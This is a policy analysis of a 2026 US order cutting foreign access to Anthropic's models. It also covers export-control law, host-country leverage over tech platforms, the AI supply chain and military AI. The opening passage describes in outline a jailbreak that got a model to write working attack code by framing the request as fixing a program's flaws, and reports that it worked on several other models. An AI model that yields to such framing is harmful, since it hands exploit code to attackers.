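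Anthropic replied that officials had misjudged the jailbreak. As it understood the technique, users asked Fable to read a particular program and repair its flaws, which defenders do every day. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write working attack code for just one flaw. Anthropic tried the same thing on eight other models, and it worked on all of them, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, which no American order could withdraw. By this reckoning, a Chinese spy could still get everything in Amazon's report elsewhere after the shutdown. Anthropic added that applying the same standard to its competitors would stop nearly all new models. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted a statute with clear and public rules to govern such decisions.

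Anthropic was probably right on the narrow technical question. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But the officials had to decide within about a day, and a company's assurances about its own product are weak evidence. Anthropic later trained a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also refuses more harmless requests. This lends some support to the person who told Axios that a prompt fix or pause would have avoided the affair.

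Some people suspected that the government cut off access because of a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted the company after it refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. Whatever the motive, foreign customers had reason to worry, because they lost the model despite having no part in the dispute between Anthropic and its government.

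### Is using a model an export?

Export control law lets the US government require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations. The bureau can publish a rule that covers everyone who sells a certain item, or it can write privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence, which lawyers call an *"is informed" letter*. The department has fairly regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world.

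The law can treat a conversation inside the United States as an export too. Under the *deemed-export rule*, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil has exported it to that person's home country. If an engineer in San Francisco shows a Kenyan colleague the design of a controlled chip, the law counts this as exporting the design to Kenya. Through this rule, the order could reach Anthropic's own foreign staff.

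It is doubtful whether the law covers the bookkeeper's use of the model. She types a question in Nairobi, and a computer in America works out the answer and sends back only that. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might be controlling: the model's weights, its answers, and access to it. The weights fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. The answers are sent abroad, and instructions for attacking a power station might well count as controlled technology, but a letter about an unpaid invoice would not. To stop her from using the model for anything at all, the government has to treat access itself as an export, or argue that the safeguards are too weak to block the dangerous answers.

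The bureau used to take a narrower view. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. House members presumably thought that existing law did not already cover it.

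The government's best answer is that a rival who can question a model may be able to copy much of what it does, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether this is enough. The deemed-export rule does not cover compiled programs, the form of software that machines run, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from one. The distillation argument also doesn't justify cutting off the bookkeeper. She sends perhaps twenty questions a day, while a laboratory copying a model would send millions, so a limit on volume would deal with the risk without ending her access.

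Customers abroad had little legal recourse. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. The US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. The 2018 Act also exempts export control decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

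Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, argued just that in a lawsuit on 23 June. It also relied on the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from using emergency economic powers to block "informational materials". The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide who was right. Members of Congress also asked, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice procedures in the 2018 Act. But Liccardo answers to voters in California, and Legion was trying to save its own business. Foreigners would have gained from either challenge, but they had no control over whether anyone brought one.

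### Voluntary reviews and trusted partners

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which took a much lighter approach. It called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Under one clause, nothing in the order authorised compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

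The administration reportedly finished this framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Companies in a "trusted partner" programme can use the most advanced models before the public can. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that people outside the administration are confused about the programme.

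*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the president, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The White House official who said that OpenAI needed no permission was right about the executive order. But OpenAI had just seen the government take its main rival's two best products off the market, which must have made a request hard to refuse.

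The present arrangement is better for the bookkeeper than the Biden administration's abandoned tiers in one respect, because she can buy Fable and Kenya faces no cap on imported computing power. It is worse for her government in another, because Kenyan officials can't argue with criteria they have never seen, whereas they could read the Biden rule, find Kenya's tier and argue for a higher one.

Being a helpful ally did not guarantee access either. The UK AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in its safeguards before Fable's release, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. Bracy quotes Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, objecting that British hospitals had been piloting it.

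### The November rule on chips

BIS has since returned to published rules, at least for chips. Companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo can't freely buy the best American chips, but they can rent time on chips in a third country. On 19 November 2026, BIS brought in a rule whose stated aim is to prevent anyone from getting round existing restrictions in this way (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

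According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to such companies. The threshold is 12 million points on the bureau's scale of processing performance, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

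For new chips, this avoids the legal problem of the June letter. BIS does not have to claim that a Chinese company renting a chip over the internet has received an export, because it controls the shipment of the chip itself, which is plainly an export. BIS goes further with data centres that already serve such companies, requiring them to get a licence within 90 days or risk losing future supplies.

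The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks that chips sent there may be diverted to China. Buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. If a Malaysian company and Microsoft each wanted to build a data centre in Johor, only the Malaysian company would have to wait for a licence. The rule therefore also gives American companies an advantage in owning other countries' computing power.

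Kenya isn't one of the five, but it might be added to the list if Nairobi had a data centre boom and officials began to suspect that the chips were reaching China.

The same rule formally abolished most of the Biden scheme, including its category for model weights. BIS therefore has no published category for controlling the weights of frontier models, although Lutnick treated two whole models as subject to its control in his letter. A foreign company can check the published rules to see if it needs a licence for a chip, but it has no similar way to find out whether it will still have access to its model next month.

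### Why AI is a better chokepoint than Facebook

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain how a state can turn ordinary commerce into a means of coercion. Many global networks run through a few hubs, since it is convenient for everyone to use the same ones. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use it, gains two kinds of power. It can watch what passes through, which they call the *panopticon effect*, and it can shut others out, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. (A *chokepoint* is a supply that others need and few control, so that whoever controls it can exert pressure by withholding it.)

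Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil.

Social media gave the United States a great deal of power to spy on foreigners, as Snowden's disclosures showed, but the government hardly used its power to cut off their access. Losing access would have hurt them, but a foreigner with a Facebook account was seldom a danger to the United States, and American officials generally believed that open networks spread ideas they liked. Even when Russia used Facebook to interfere in the 2016 election, Facebook removed the accounts involved rather than shutting out all Russians.

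Those reasons for restraint are weaker with frontier AI. The model that writes the bookkeeper's letters might also help someone hack an American bank, so officials have a security reason to deny it to foreigners they know nothing about. Computing power is also scarce in a way that Facebook accounts never were, and a government might want its own companies and agencies to have it first. The precedent of social media therefore understates the risk of losing access to AI.

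AI models are a weaker chokepoint than SWIFT in one way. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, and a rival network is of little use until they join it. A company that loses an American model can switch to an open-weight one without waiting for anyone else. Advanced chips are harder to replace than models, so the November rule may matter more in the long run than the June letter, though it attracted less anger abroad.

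### What Europe did about GPS

GPS is a better guide than Facebook to how allies respond to a service that the home state can cut off. Like frontier AI, it was useful to both civilians and soldiers, and foreigners came to depend on it while Washington controlled it. Even after the United States stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000, Europe chose to build its own system.

European governments approved the development of their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 2002. The United States had never cut off their access to GPS and had recently made it more useful to them. It had also lobbied against Galileo, partly because it feared that a European signal would interfere with its ability to deny navigation to an enemy. The two sides settled the technical part of that dispute in 2004. In 2007, the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would be unable to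 degrade the civilian signal. The Europeans kept building Galileo because, even with that promise, the United States would still control the GPS satellites.

If allies treat AI in the same way, the return of Fable will not reassure them much. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, for Deutsche Welle, that some European lawmakers were already calling the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. Rasser thinks allies are bypassing the United States because its export control decisions have become unpredictable.

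But Galileo also shows how slow and expensive this is. It began offering services only in December 2016, more than 14 years after its approval, and by then had cost billions of euros. It was still useful despite the delay, because a position accurate to a few metres helped a lorry driver as much in 2016 as it would have in 2002. Phones can also combine Galileo and GPS signals to get a better position than either gives alone. An AI model that arrived 14 years late would be useless for anything competitive. Europe could copy GPS once and then maintain its own system, but it would have to keep catching up with the best American models.

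Sharing a system with allies doesn't remove the problem either. Britain helped pay for and build Galileo, but after it voted to leave the European Union, the EU moved to exclude it from the encrypted signal meant for governments and armed forces. Britain set aside £92 million to plan its own system, then abandoned the project in 2020. A small country that joins a European or African AI project to avoid depending on the United States would need to consider what happens if it falls out with its partners.

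### How much restraint the episode shows

The June order can support either a pessimistic or an optimistic forecast. One official's letter took the most advanced models away from users worldwide within hours, which no American official ever did with a social network. But the order lasted less than three weeks. Rozenshtein observed at the time that the government also wanted a quick settlement, since a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. American companies want foreign revenue, and each week without Fable gave their customers another reason to try a Chinese model.

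This pressure was real, but the ban's short duration is weak evidence that the pressure ended it. On the first day, an official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*) that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. The order could therefore have ended at about the same time even if no ally had complained. Lutnick also gave different reasons for lifting it, namely that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on the release of future models and report malicious activity to the US government. Anthropic made none of these promises to a foreign customer or ally.

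American organisations got Mythos back first. Fable, which earned money from a mass market, returned to all its users at the same time, while Mythos's foreign partners were still waiting. Commercial pressure seems to protect products with many paying customers better than the most capable models, which few people are allowed to use. The bookkeeper may therefore be safer from a long cut-off than Kenya's central bank would be if it came to depend on a model like Mythos.

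She may also have had some accidental protection in June. Because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, the order cut off Americans too, and they had lawyers, votes and access to journalists. If AI companies start checking passports, as banks do, the next order could exempt Americans. That order would disrupt less business at home, so the government would find it easier to issue and keep in force.

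The risk of such an order costs money even if the order never comes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank in Nairobi would lose $50,000 for each day without its American model, and estimates a 10% chance of a 20-day cut-off in any given year. Its expected loss is $100,000 a year. Keeping a second model tested and ready would reduce the daily loss to $10,000 and the expected loss to $20,000 a year. If the second model costs $60,000 a year, the bank should pay for it, because it reduces the expected loss by $80,000. The bank then pays that $60,000 even in years without a cut-off. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer whom Bracy quotes, already advises companies to plan for losing access to AI models.

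Lutnick kept the power to restrict access after he lifted the controls. In his letter of 26 June, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". When he lifted the controls four days later, he warned that the department could reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. On Pettit's view of freedom, foreign customers were under American domination before the order and remained so after it ended. A Kenyan minister who wants to tax American AI companies might now drop the idea in case Washington retaliates. If so, the power will have changed Kenyan policy although nobody in Washington had used it or heard of the tax.

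## What host governments can threaten

Kenya can make threats of its own. A host state has no say in American elections, but it controls what happens on its territory, and several governments have used that control to make American social media companies comply with their demands. These methods may work less well on AI companies, but AI companies depend on foreign countries for some things that Facebook never needed.

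### Five kinds of pressure

The bluntest method is to order internet providers to block a service. This works only if the providers obey and most users don't get round the block with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country. Nigeria blocked Twitter in June 2021, and *How Language, Culture, and Geography shape Online Dialogue* (2024) reports that Nigerians soon turned to VPNs. Most who signed up to Koo, an Indian rival, did not stay. The government lifted the ban in January 2022 after reaching an agreement with Twitter.

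Fines are less disruptive because users keep the service, but the government has to be able to collect them. The European Union can collect fines from Google because Google has offices, bank accounts and paying advertisers in Europe. A court can also seize any assets a company has within the court's jurisdiction.

Governments can threaten employees too. In September 2021, Russia threatened to prosecute local staff of Apple and Google, and both companies removed a voting app made by allies of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. A company can escape such threats by closing its local office, so India requires large platforms to employ a compliance officer who lives in the country and can face prosecution.

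Finally, a government can make obedience a condition of doing business. In *Why Global Platform Governance is a Sham*, Drezner (2022) treats the size of the domestic market as the main source of this power. Companies prefer one set of rules everywhere, so they tend to adopt those of their largest markets. But companies can also threaten to leave. In *Responding to platform firm power*, Garcia Calvo, Kenney and Zysman (2024) argue that countries without platforms of their own are particularly vulnerable, because they may have no substitute. In 2023, for example, Meta stopped showing news in Canada rather than pay publishers for it under a new law.

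### Brazil and X

In 2024, Brazil used all five methods against X, formerly Twitter. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice, was investigating people accused of spreading anti-democratic messages and had ordered X to block some of their accounts. By its own count, X had blocked 223 accounts for Brazilian courts since 2020. But its owner, Elon Musk, now refused to comply, and Moraes fined the company. On 17 August, X closed its Brazilian office, saying Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative.

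Brazilian law requires foreign companies to have such a representative. Moraes gave X 24 hours to appoint one, and when it didn't, he ordered a nationwide block on 30 August. Anyone who used a VPN to reach X risked a fine of about $9,000 a day. Moraes also froze the bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet provider owned by another of Musk's companies. Starlink first told the regulator that it would not block X, but reversed its position within days (Carvalho, *Elon Musk backs down in fight with Brazil*, 2024). On 11 September, Moraes ordered 18.35 million reais transferred from the two companies' accounts to the treasury (JURIST, *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts*, 2024).

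Some of these measures went further than democracies usually go. Platformer's *X gets banned in Brazil* notes that Moraes at first ordered Apple and Google to block VPN apps as well, but quickly withdrew the order. Fortune (2024) cites a Financial Times report that most Brazilians thought he was exceeding his authority.

X had about 22 million users in Brazil, one-sixth as many as Instagram, according to *Brazilians turn to new digital outlets after ban of Musk's X* (Biller and Ortutay, 2024). After the ban, many moved to Threads, which belongs to Meta, or to Bluesky, a smaller American network that looks much like the old Twitter. Bluesky gained 2.6 million users in about a week, 85% of them Brazilian, so roughly one in ten of X's Brazilian users may have joined. *A Blue Start* (2025), a study of Bluesky's data, finds that new accounts and the links between them both spiked at the time of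 the ban. Meta gave no figures for Threads.

The ban made everyone in Brazil leave X at once, which the American students in the TikTok experiment could not arrange for themselves. A Brazilian who quit X alone would have lost her audience, but in September 2024 much of that audience was looking for her on Bluesky. Jefferson Nascimento, a human rights lawyer, made lists of accounts for newcomers to follow, partly so that they wouldn't all rush back if X returned. X now had a reason to return quickly, because the network effect that had kept people there could start keeping them on Bluesky.

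X gave in during September. It blocked the accounts and appointed a representative, but JURIST's *X must pay fines to resume activities in Brazil* (2024) reports that Moraes also insisted on the fines. Currence's *Elon Musk Backs Down in his Feud with Brazilian Courts* (2024) lists 18.3 million reais in earlier fines and a further 10 million after the regulator found that an update to X's app let users get around the block. Agência Brasil's *Justice Moraes orders unblocking of social network X in Brazil* (2024) puts the total at 28.6 million reais. X briefly delayed the process by sending the money to the wrong bank account, and Moraes lifted the ban on 8 October, two days after Brazil's local elections.

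The fines came to about $5.2 million, or 24 cents for each Brazilian user, so they are unlikely to have made Musk back down. The loss of the market is a better explanation. The anthropologist David Nemer, quoted in Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024), says that only one country generates more data on X than Brazil. X had already obeyed similar orders elsewhere, including in Turkey, so Musk was not refusing on principle. The freezing of Starlink's accounts probably mattered too, but few companies have an owner with another business in the same country that a judge can put pressure on.

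### When a threat is believable

A simple model helps separate the reasons Brazil won. Let *M* be a company's yearly profit in a country, *C* the yearly cost of obeying a rule there, and *p* the company's estimate of the probability that it would be blocked for refusing. The company obeys when *C* is less than *p* × *M*.

Blocking a company for breaking a rule makes sense for a host government only if the rule is worth more to the government than the combined harm from losing the service and from retaliation by the company's home state. If it isn't, the company can guess that the government is bluffing.

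Suppose *M* is $60 million and *C* is $10 million, so the company would rather obey than lose the market. The table gives invented figures for the government's side, in millions of dollars a year.

| Service | Value of the rule (*V*) | Lost service (*L*) | Retaliation (*T*) | Is blocking worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social network | 100 | 40 | 20 | Yes: 100 is more than 60 |
| AI in hospitals, banks and ministries | 100 | 900 | 20 | No: 100 is less than 920 |
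| The same AI, with a tested backup | 100 | 50 | 20 | Yes: 100 is more than 70 |
| The same AI and backup, with heavier retaliation | 100 | 50 | 60 | No: 100 is less than 110 |

The social network obeys because the threat to block it is believable. The AI company would lose just as much from a block and give up just as little by obeying, but it can safely refuse. Only *L* differs between the two cases. Brazilians who lost X could post on Threads the same evening, whereas a hospital that loses the system that reads its scans has to keep patients waiting. A government that threatens to block AI its institutions rely on would therefore achieve less than Brazil's success suggests.

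A backup model makes a host government's threat against an AI supplier believable again. A bank in Nairobi that keeps a second model ready in case the US government cuts off the first also unintentionally strengthens Kenya's bargaining position with the first model's supplier.

A government can also threaten something smaller than a nationwide block. Kenya could leave existing systems alone but exclude the company from its next government contract. If that cost the company $15 million, obeying the rule for $10 million would still be cheaper. Kenya would lose perhaps $5 million by choosing a more expensive supplier, plus the $20 million in retaliation, well below the $100 million the rule is worth. Fines would also put pressure on the company without costing Kenya more than the rule is worth.

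Governments do best if they bargain with an AI company early, before their hospitals depend on its service. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored access four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women without their consent. Both restored access within about a month, after X promised safeguards. Neither country is an especially large market, but both could block Grok with little disruption because hardly anything important there depended on it.

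The model is less encouraging for very small markets. If the company earned only $4 million a year in Kenya, it would leave rather than spend $10 million to comply with a rule, however determined the government was.

### What Washington does in return

Brazil had little retaliation to fear in 2024, because the Biden administration took no action over X. In July 2025, the Trump administration announced tariffs of 50% on many Brazilian goods and imposed financial sanctions on Moraes. It objected to Brazil's treatment of American platforms and to the prosecution of the former president Jair Bolsonaro, so the tariffs can't be attributed to platform rules alone. The court convicted Bolsonaro anyway, and Washington lifted the sanctions on Moraes that December.

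Other countries gave way to pressure from the United States. Canada abandoned a tax on large technology companies in June 2025, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Munger (2025), in *“Reciprocal” Digital Sovereignity*, sees this as part of a pattern in which the United States requires other countries to give up control over digital services in return for trade. He also cites a Financial Times report that the European Commission had stalled an investigation into X while it sought a trade deal. But the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025. The State Department then imposed entry bans on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's platform rules, and on four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

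The US Trade Representative also named companies that Washington might punish, including Mistral AI, Europe's best-known developer of AI models, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. In June 2026, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries that planned digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

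A month later, the EU fined Google €890 million for steering consumers towards its own services. The next day, Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But a new investigation would take months, and Trump has carried out some tariff threats and dropped others (Transport Topics, *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*). He had made a similar threat in September 2025 after the EU fined Google $3.5 billion (The Washington Times, 2025), and the EU still fined the company again.

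Supporters of retaliation see it as a response to discrimination, not as bullying. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, argues that the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, discriminates against American companies. Whoever is right, the threats raise *T*, and they matter most to countries that depend on American trade. Canada, which sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, had more to fear than the EU did.

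With AI, the home state could retaliate by withholding the technology itself. If Kenya blocked one American model, Washington could restrict access to the others, as it restricted all foreigners' access to two models in June 2026. Kenya would then need a backup model that Washington can't withdraw.

### The EU AI Act as a test

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most ambitious attempt by a host government to regulate foreign AI models. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, explain the models to companies that build on them, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

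The strictest rules cover models that the Act classifies as a systemic risk, and it presumes that any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations belongs in this class. The developer must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

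The Commission's power to fine these developers began only on 2 August 2026, and models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short a time to judge enforcement. Before it could issue fines, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025, which gives developers a recognised way to show that they follow the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it must still follow the Act.

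These signatures fit the model well, since the EU has about 450 million mostly prosperous people and complying with the rules costs little compared with training a frontier model. The signatures are weaker evidence that the Act changed the products, because several developers were already testing for dangerous capabilities and publishing safety frameworks, and California now requires something similar. The summaries of training data are a clearer case of the Act's influence, since developers had been disclosing less and less about what they trained on.

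Some companies did withhold AI products from Europe, though they mostly blamed other laws. In 2024, Meta said it would not release its new multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. The main dispute was over whether data protection law let it train on Europeans' posts. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones and blamed the Digital Markets Act for the delay. So strict rules can delay some products or keep them out of Europe, but the leading developers have not abandoned the market.

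The EU has postponed part of its AI Act. The rules on high-risk uses, such as AI that decides who gets a loan, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the following May negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to put off most of these rules until December 2027. American pressure may have contributed, but the technical standards were also late, and European companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral had publicly asked for a pause.

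As with the American state laws, the bookkeeper may benefit from a fix made for the EU, but the developer will report serious incidents to EU authorities rather than Kenyan ones. The developer can also easily limit a feature such as an objection form to European users.

### What AI companies need from other countries

Facebook needed little from most foreign countries except their users. Frontier AI also needs equipment, materials, electricity and people, and many of these come from outside the United States. Winter-Levy therefore considers holding a supply chain chokepoint valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI poses the greatest threat to middle powers.

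The Netherlands is the middle power most likely to have leverage over the United States, because the Dutch company ASML makes all the world's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits of the most advanced chips. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan tested that leverage by interviewing former American and Dutch officials about a dispute from 2022 to 2024, when Washington wanted ASML to stop selling some of its older machines to China.

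The Dutch had good reason to resist American pressure to restrict exports of some ASML machines to China. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, and China accounted for 70% of its sales of those machines that year. The Dutch still imposed controls in June 2023, and would not have done so as early without that pressure. Dutch licences then let shipments continue, and China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. The US government complained when it found out, and the Dutch revoked licences in January 2024.

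Washington could also have used its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Former officials gave several reasons for not doing so, mainly a wish to preserve alliances, but none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. ASML's light source comes from San Diego, and the company makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, so a Dutch embargo would have ruined ASML along with its customers. Dylan concludes that a useful chokepoint must be hard to replace, hurt the other side more than its owner, and belong to a country that can survive any retaliation.

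This is strong evidence that owning a vital supplier doesn't automatically bring influence. It is weaker evidence that a threat would fail, because the Dutch never made one. Their dispute was over sales to China, and a country whose hospitals had just lost their AI might accept far more harm to get its way. On the other hand, the officials Dylan interviewed worked for a president who valued alliances, and a less friendly administration might have treated the Dutch more harshly.

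South Korea is in a similar position with memory. Two of its companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. An embargo would slow American AI badly, but South Korea would also lose some of its most valuable exports, and it relies on American troops for its defence.

Japan supplies many of the chemicals used in chipmaking and has tried to use them as leverage. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened controls on exports of three of them to South Korea. Korean companies found other suppliers and made more at home, so Japanese firms lost business. ORF Middle East thinks export controls on China have similarly sped up Chinese work on lithography.

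China has the strongest hold on minerals because it refines most of the world's rare earths. After it tightened export controls on them in 2025, the United States agreed to cut some tariffs and suspend a new export control rule for a year. China met Dylan's three conditions because it could withstand American countermeasures, which few other countries could do. A country that mines ore but has to send it to China for refining has a weaker hold.

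Countries with spare electricity and land can offer sites for data centres. The Gulf states have both, as well as money to invest. Kenya has geothermal power, and in 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced plans for a data centre that would run on it. Kenya could ask for something in return, such as computing time for its universities, but only before construction starts, and the companies could choose a less demanding country instead. Afterwards, Kenya could threaten to cut the power, but that would frighten off other investors, and the US government could refuse to license replacement chips.

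Talent is harder still to use as a threat. Indian engineers work throughout the American AI industry, but to withhold them, the Indian government would have to stop its citizens from taking better jobs abroad. It could instead pay them to stay, which takes money and years.

For countries like Kenya, which control no vital part of the AI supply chain, buying together may be more promising. Suppose five East African governments each offer a developer a contract that would bring it $300,000 a year in profit. No single contract would persuade it to spend $1 million a year on testing its safeguards in Swahili, but all five together would bring it $1.5 million. Each government would have to accept common terms and turn down any better private offer. If two dropped out, the remaining contracts would bring in only $900,000, and the developer would refuse.

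Europe, Japan and South Korea together would have much more to bargain with than East Africa does. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, describes some middle powers as "technological swing states" between the United States and China. Such a country can also bargain by offering to buy from the other side. The record of social media platforms therefore understates what host states can do, at least for the few that hold something scarce, though this extra leverage does little for the many that don't.

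### Governments and the people they govern

A government that can make a foreign company obey won't necessarily use that power to benefit its people. Russia used it to get an opposition app removed during an election. Nigeria blocked Twitter two days after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari that many readers took as a threat to separatists. Drezner observes that, as more countries become autocratic, more governments want the kind of content rules that China has.

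Even Brazil's victory looks different depending on who is judging it. Moraes was enforcing Brazilian law against people he suspected of attacking democracy, and a panel of his fellow justices unanimously upheld the ban. But according to the Brazilian outlet UOL, the accounts X had blocked for the courts belonged mainly to supporters of Bolsonaro, the judge's political opponents. Brazilians who followed those accounts could no longer read their posts on X because their own state had ordered the blocks.

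Governments already make such demands of AI companies. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In February 2024, Google's Gemini told a user that some experts had described policies of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as fascist. A minister accused Google of breaking Indian law, and the government soon told companies to seek permission before releasing unreliable models. It dropped that requirement two weeks later, after an industry outcry.

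If Kenya gained enough influence to change how an American model behaves, it might demand better safeguards against fraud in Swahili, but also that the model refuse to help anyone write a leaflet against the president. In June 2025, Kenya's communications regulator ordered broadcasters to stop showing anti-government protests live. A Kenyan court suspended the order, and Kenyan users would need the same court to protect them from a similar order to an AI company.

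## Armed force and cyber defence

A Kenyan court can suspend an order from Kenya's own regulator, but it can't stop a foreign government from spying on Kenyans or bombing them. AI differs from social media most in its military uses. Facebook spread the Myanmar army's incitement and passed users' data to American intelligence agencies, but it had no weapons, and hosting the biggest social networks did not make the United States much stronger in battle. AI may well make the country that leads in it much stronger, because a model that can write a bookkeeper's letters can also help an army decide what to bomb.

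Soldiers and police found uses for social media. In 2015, US Air Force general Hawk Carlisle said analysts had spotted a post by an Islamic State fighter boasting about his headquarters. American bombs destroyed the building 22 hours later. American police departments paid the company Geofeedia to follow protesters' posts, and during the Covid pandemic the US military used fake Twitter accounts to turn Filipinos against China's vaccine. GZERO Media calls Syria's civil war the first social media war because the Syrian government used the platforms to spread misinformation.

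Most of these methods gave the United States no lasting advantage, since any government can read public posts and open fake accounts. The main exception was PRISM, the National Security Agency (NSA) programme that Snowden exposed. No other country could copy it, because it relied on American legal authority over the internet companies. Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, explains that the US Constitution limits government surveillance of domestic communications but not of foreigners abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333 authorise agencies to intercept foreigners' messages. The same law applies when an agency uses AI, so the platform precedent is a fair guide to foreigners' legal position under surveillance. It is of very little help in judging AI's wider military effects,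 because AI also improves weapons.

### From reading messages to choosing targets

If an agency intercepts a million five-minute phone calls in Swahili, one person would need about 42 years of full-time work to listen to them all. Without AI, the agency can only sample the calls or pick out particular numbers. A model can transcribe and summarise them all, and list everyone who mentioned a certain minister. The Pentagon has used Anthropic's Claude in connection with "various military operations" since 2024, according to the D.C. Circuit appeals court's order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses.

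The next step is target selection. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to sort drone footage by computer, and its successor, the Maven Smart System, helps officers select targets from many kinds of data. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that American officials value Maven's speed because it lets them keep disabling Iranian forces before Iran can rebuild them. Observers worry that the same speed will lead to strikes on the wrong sites.

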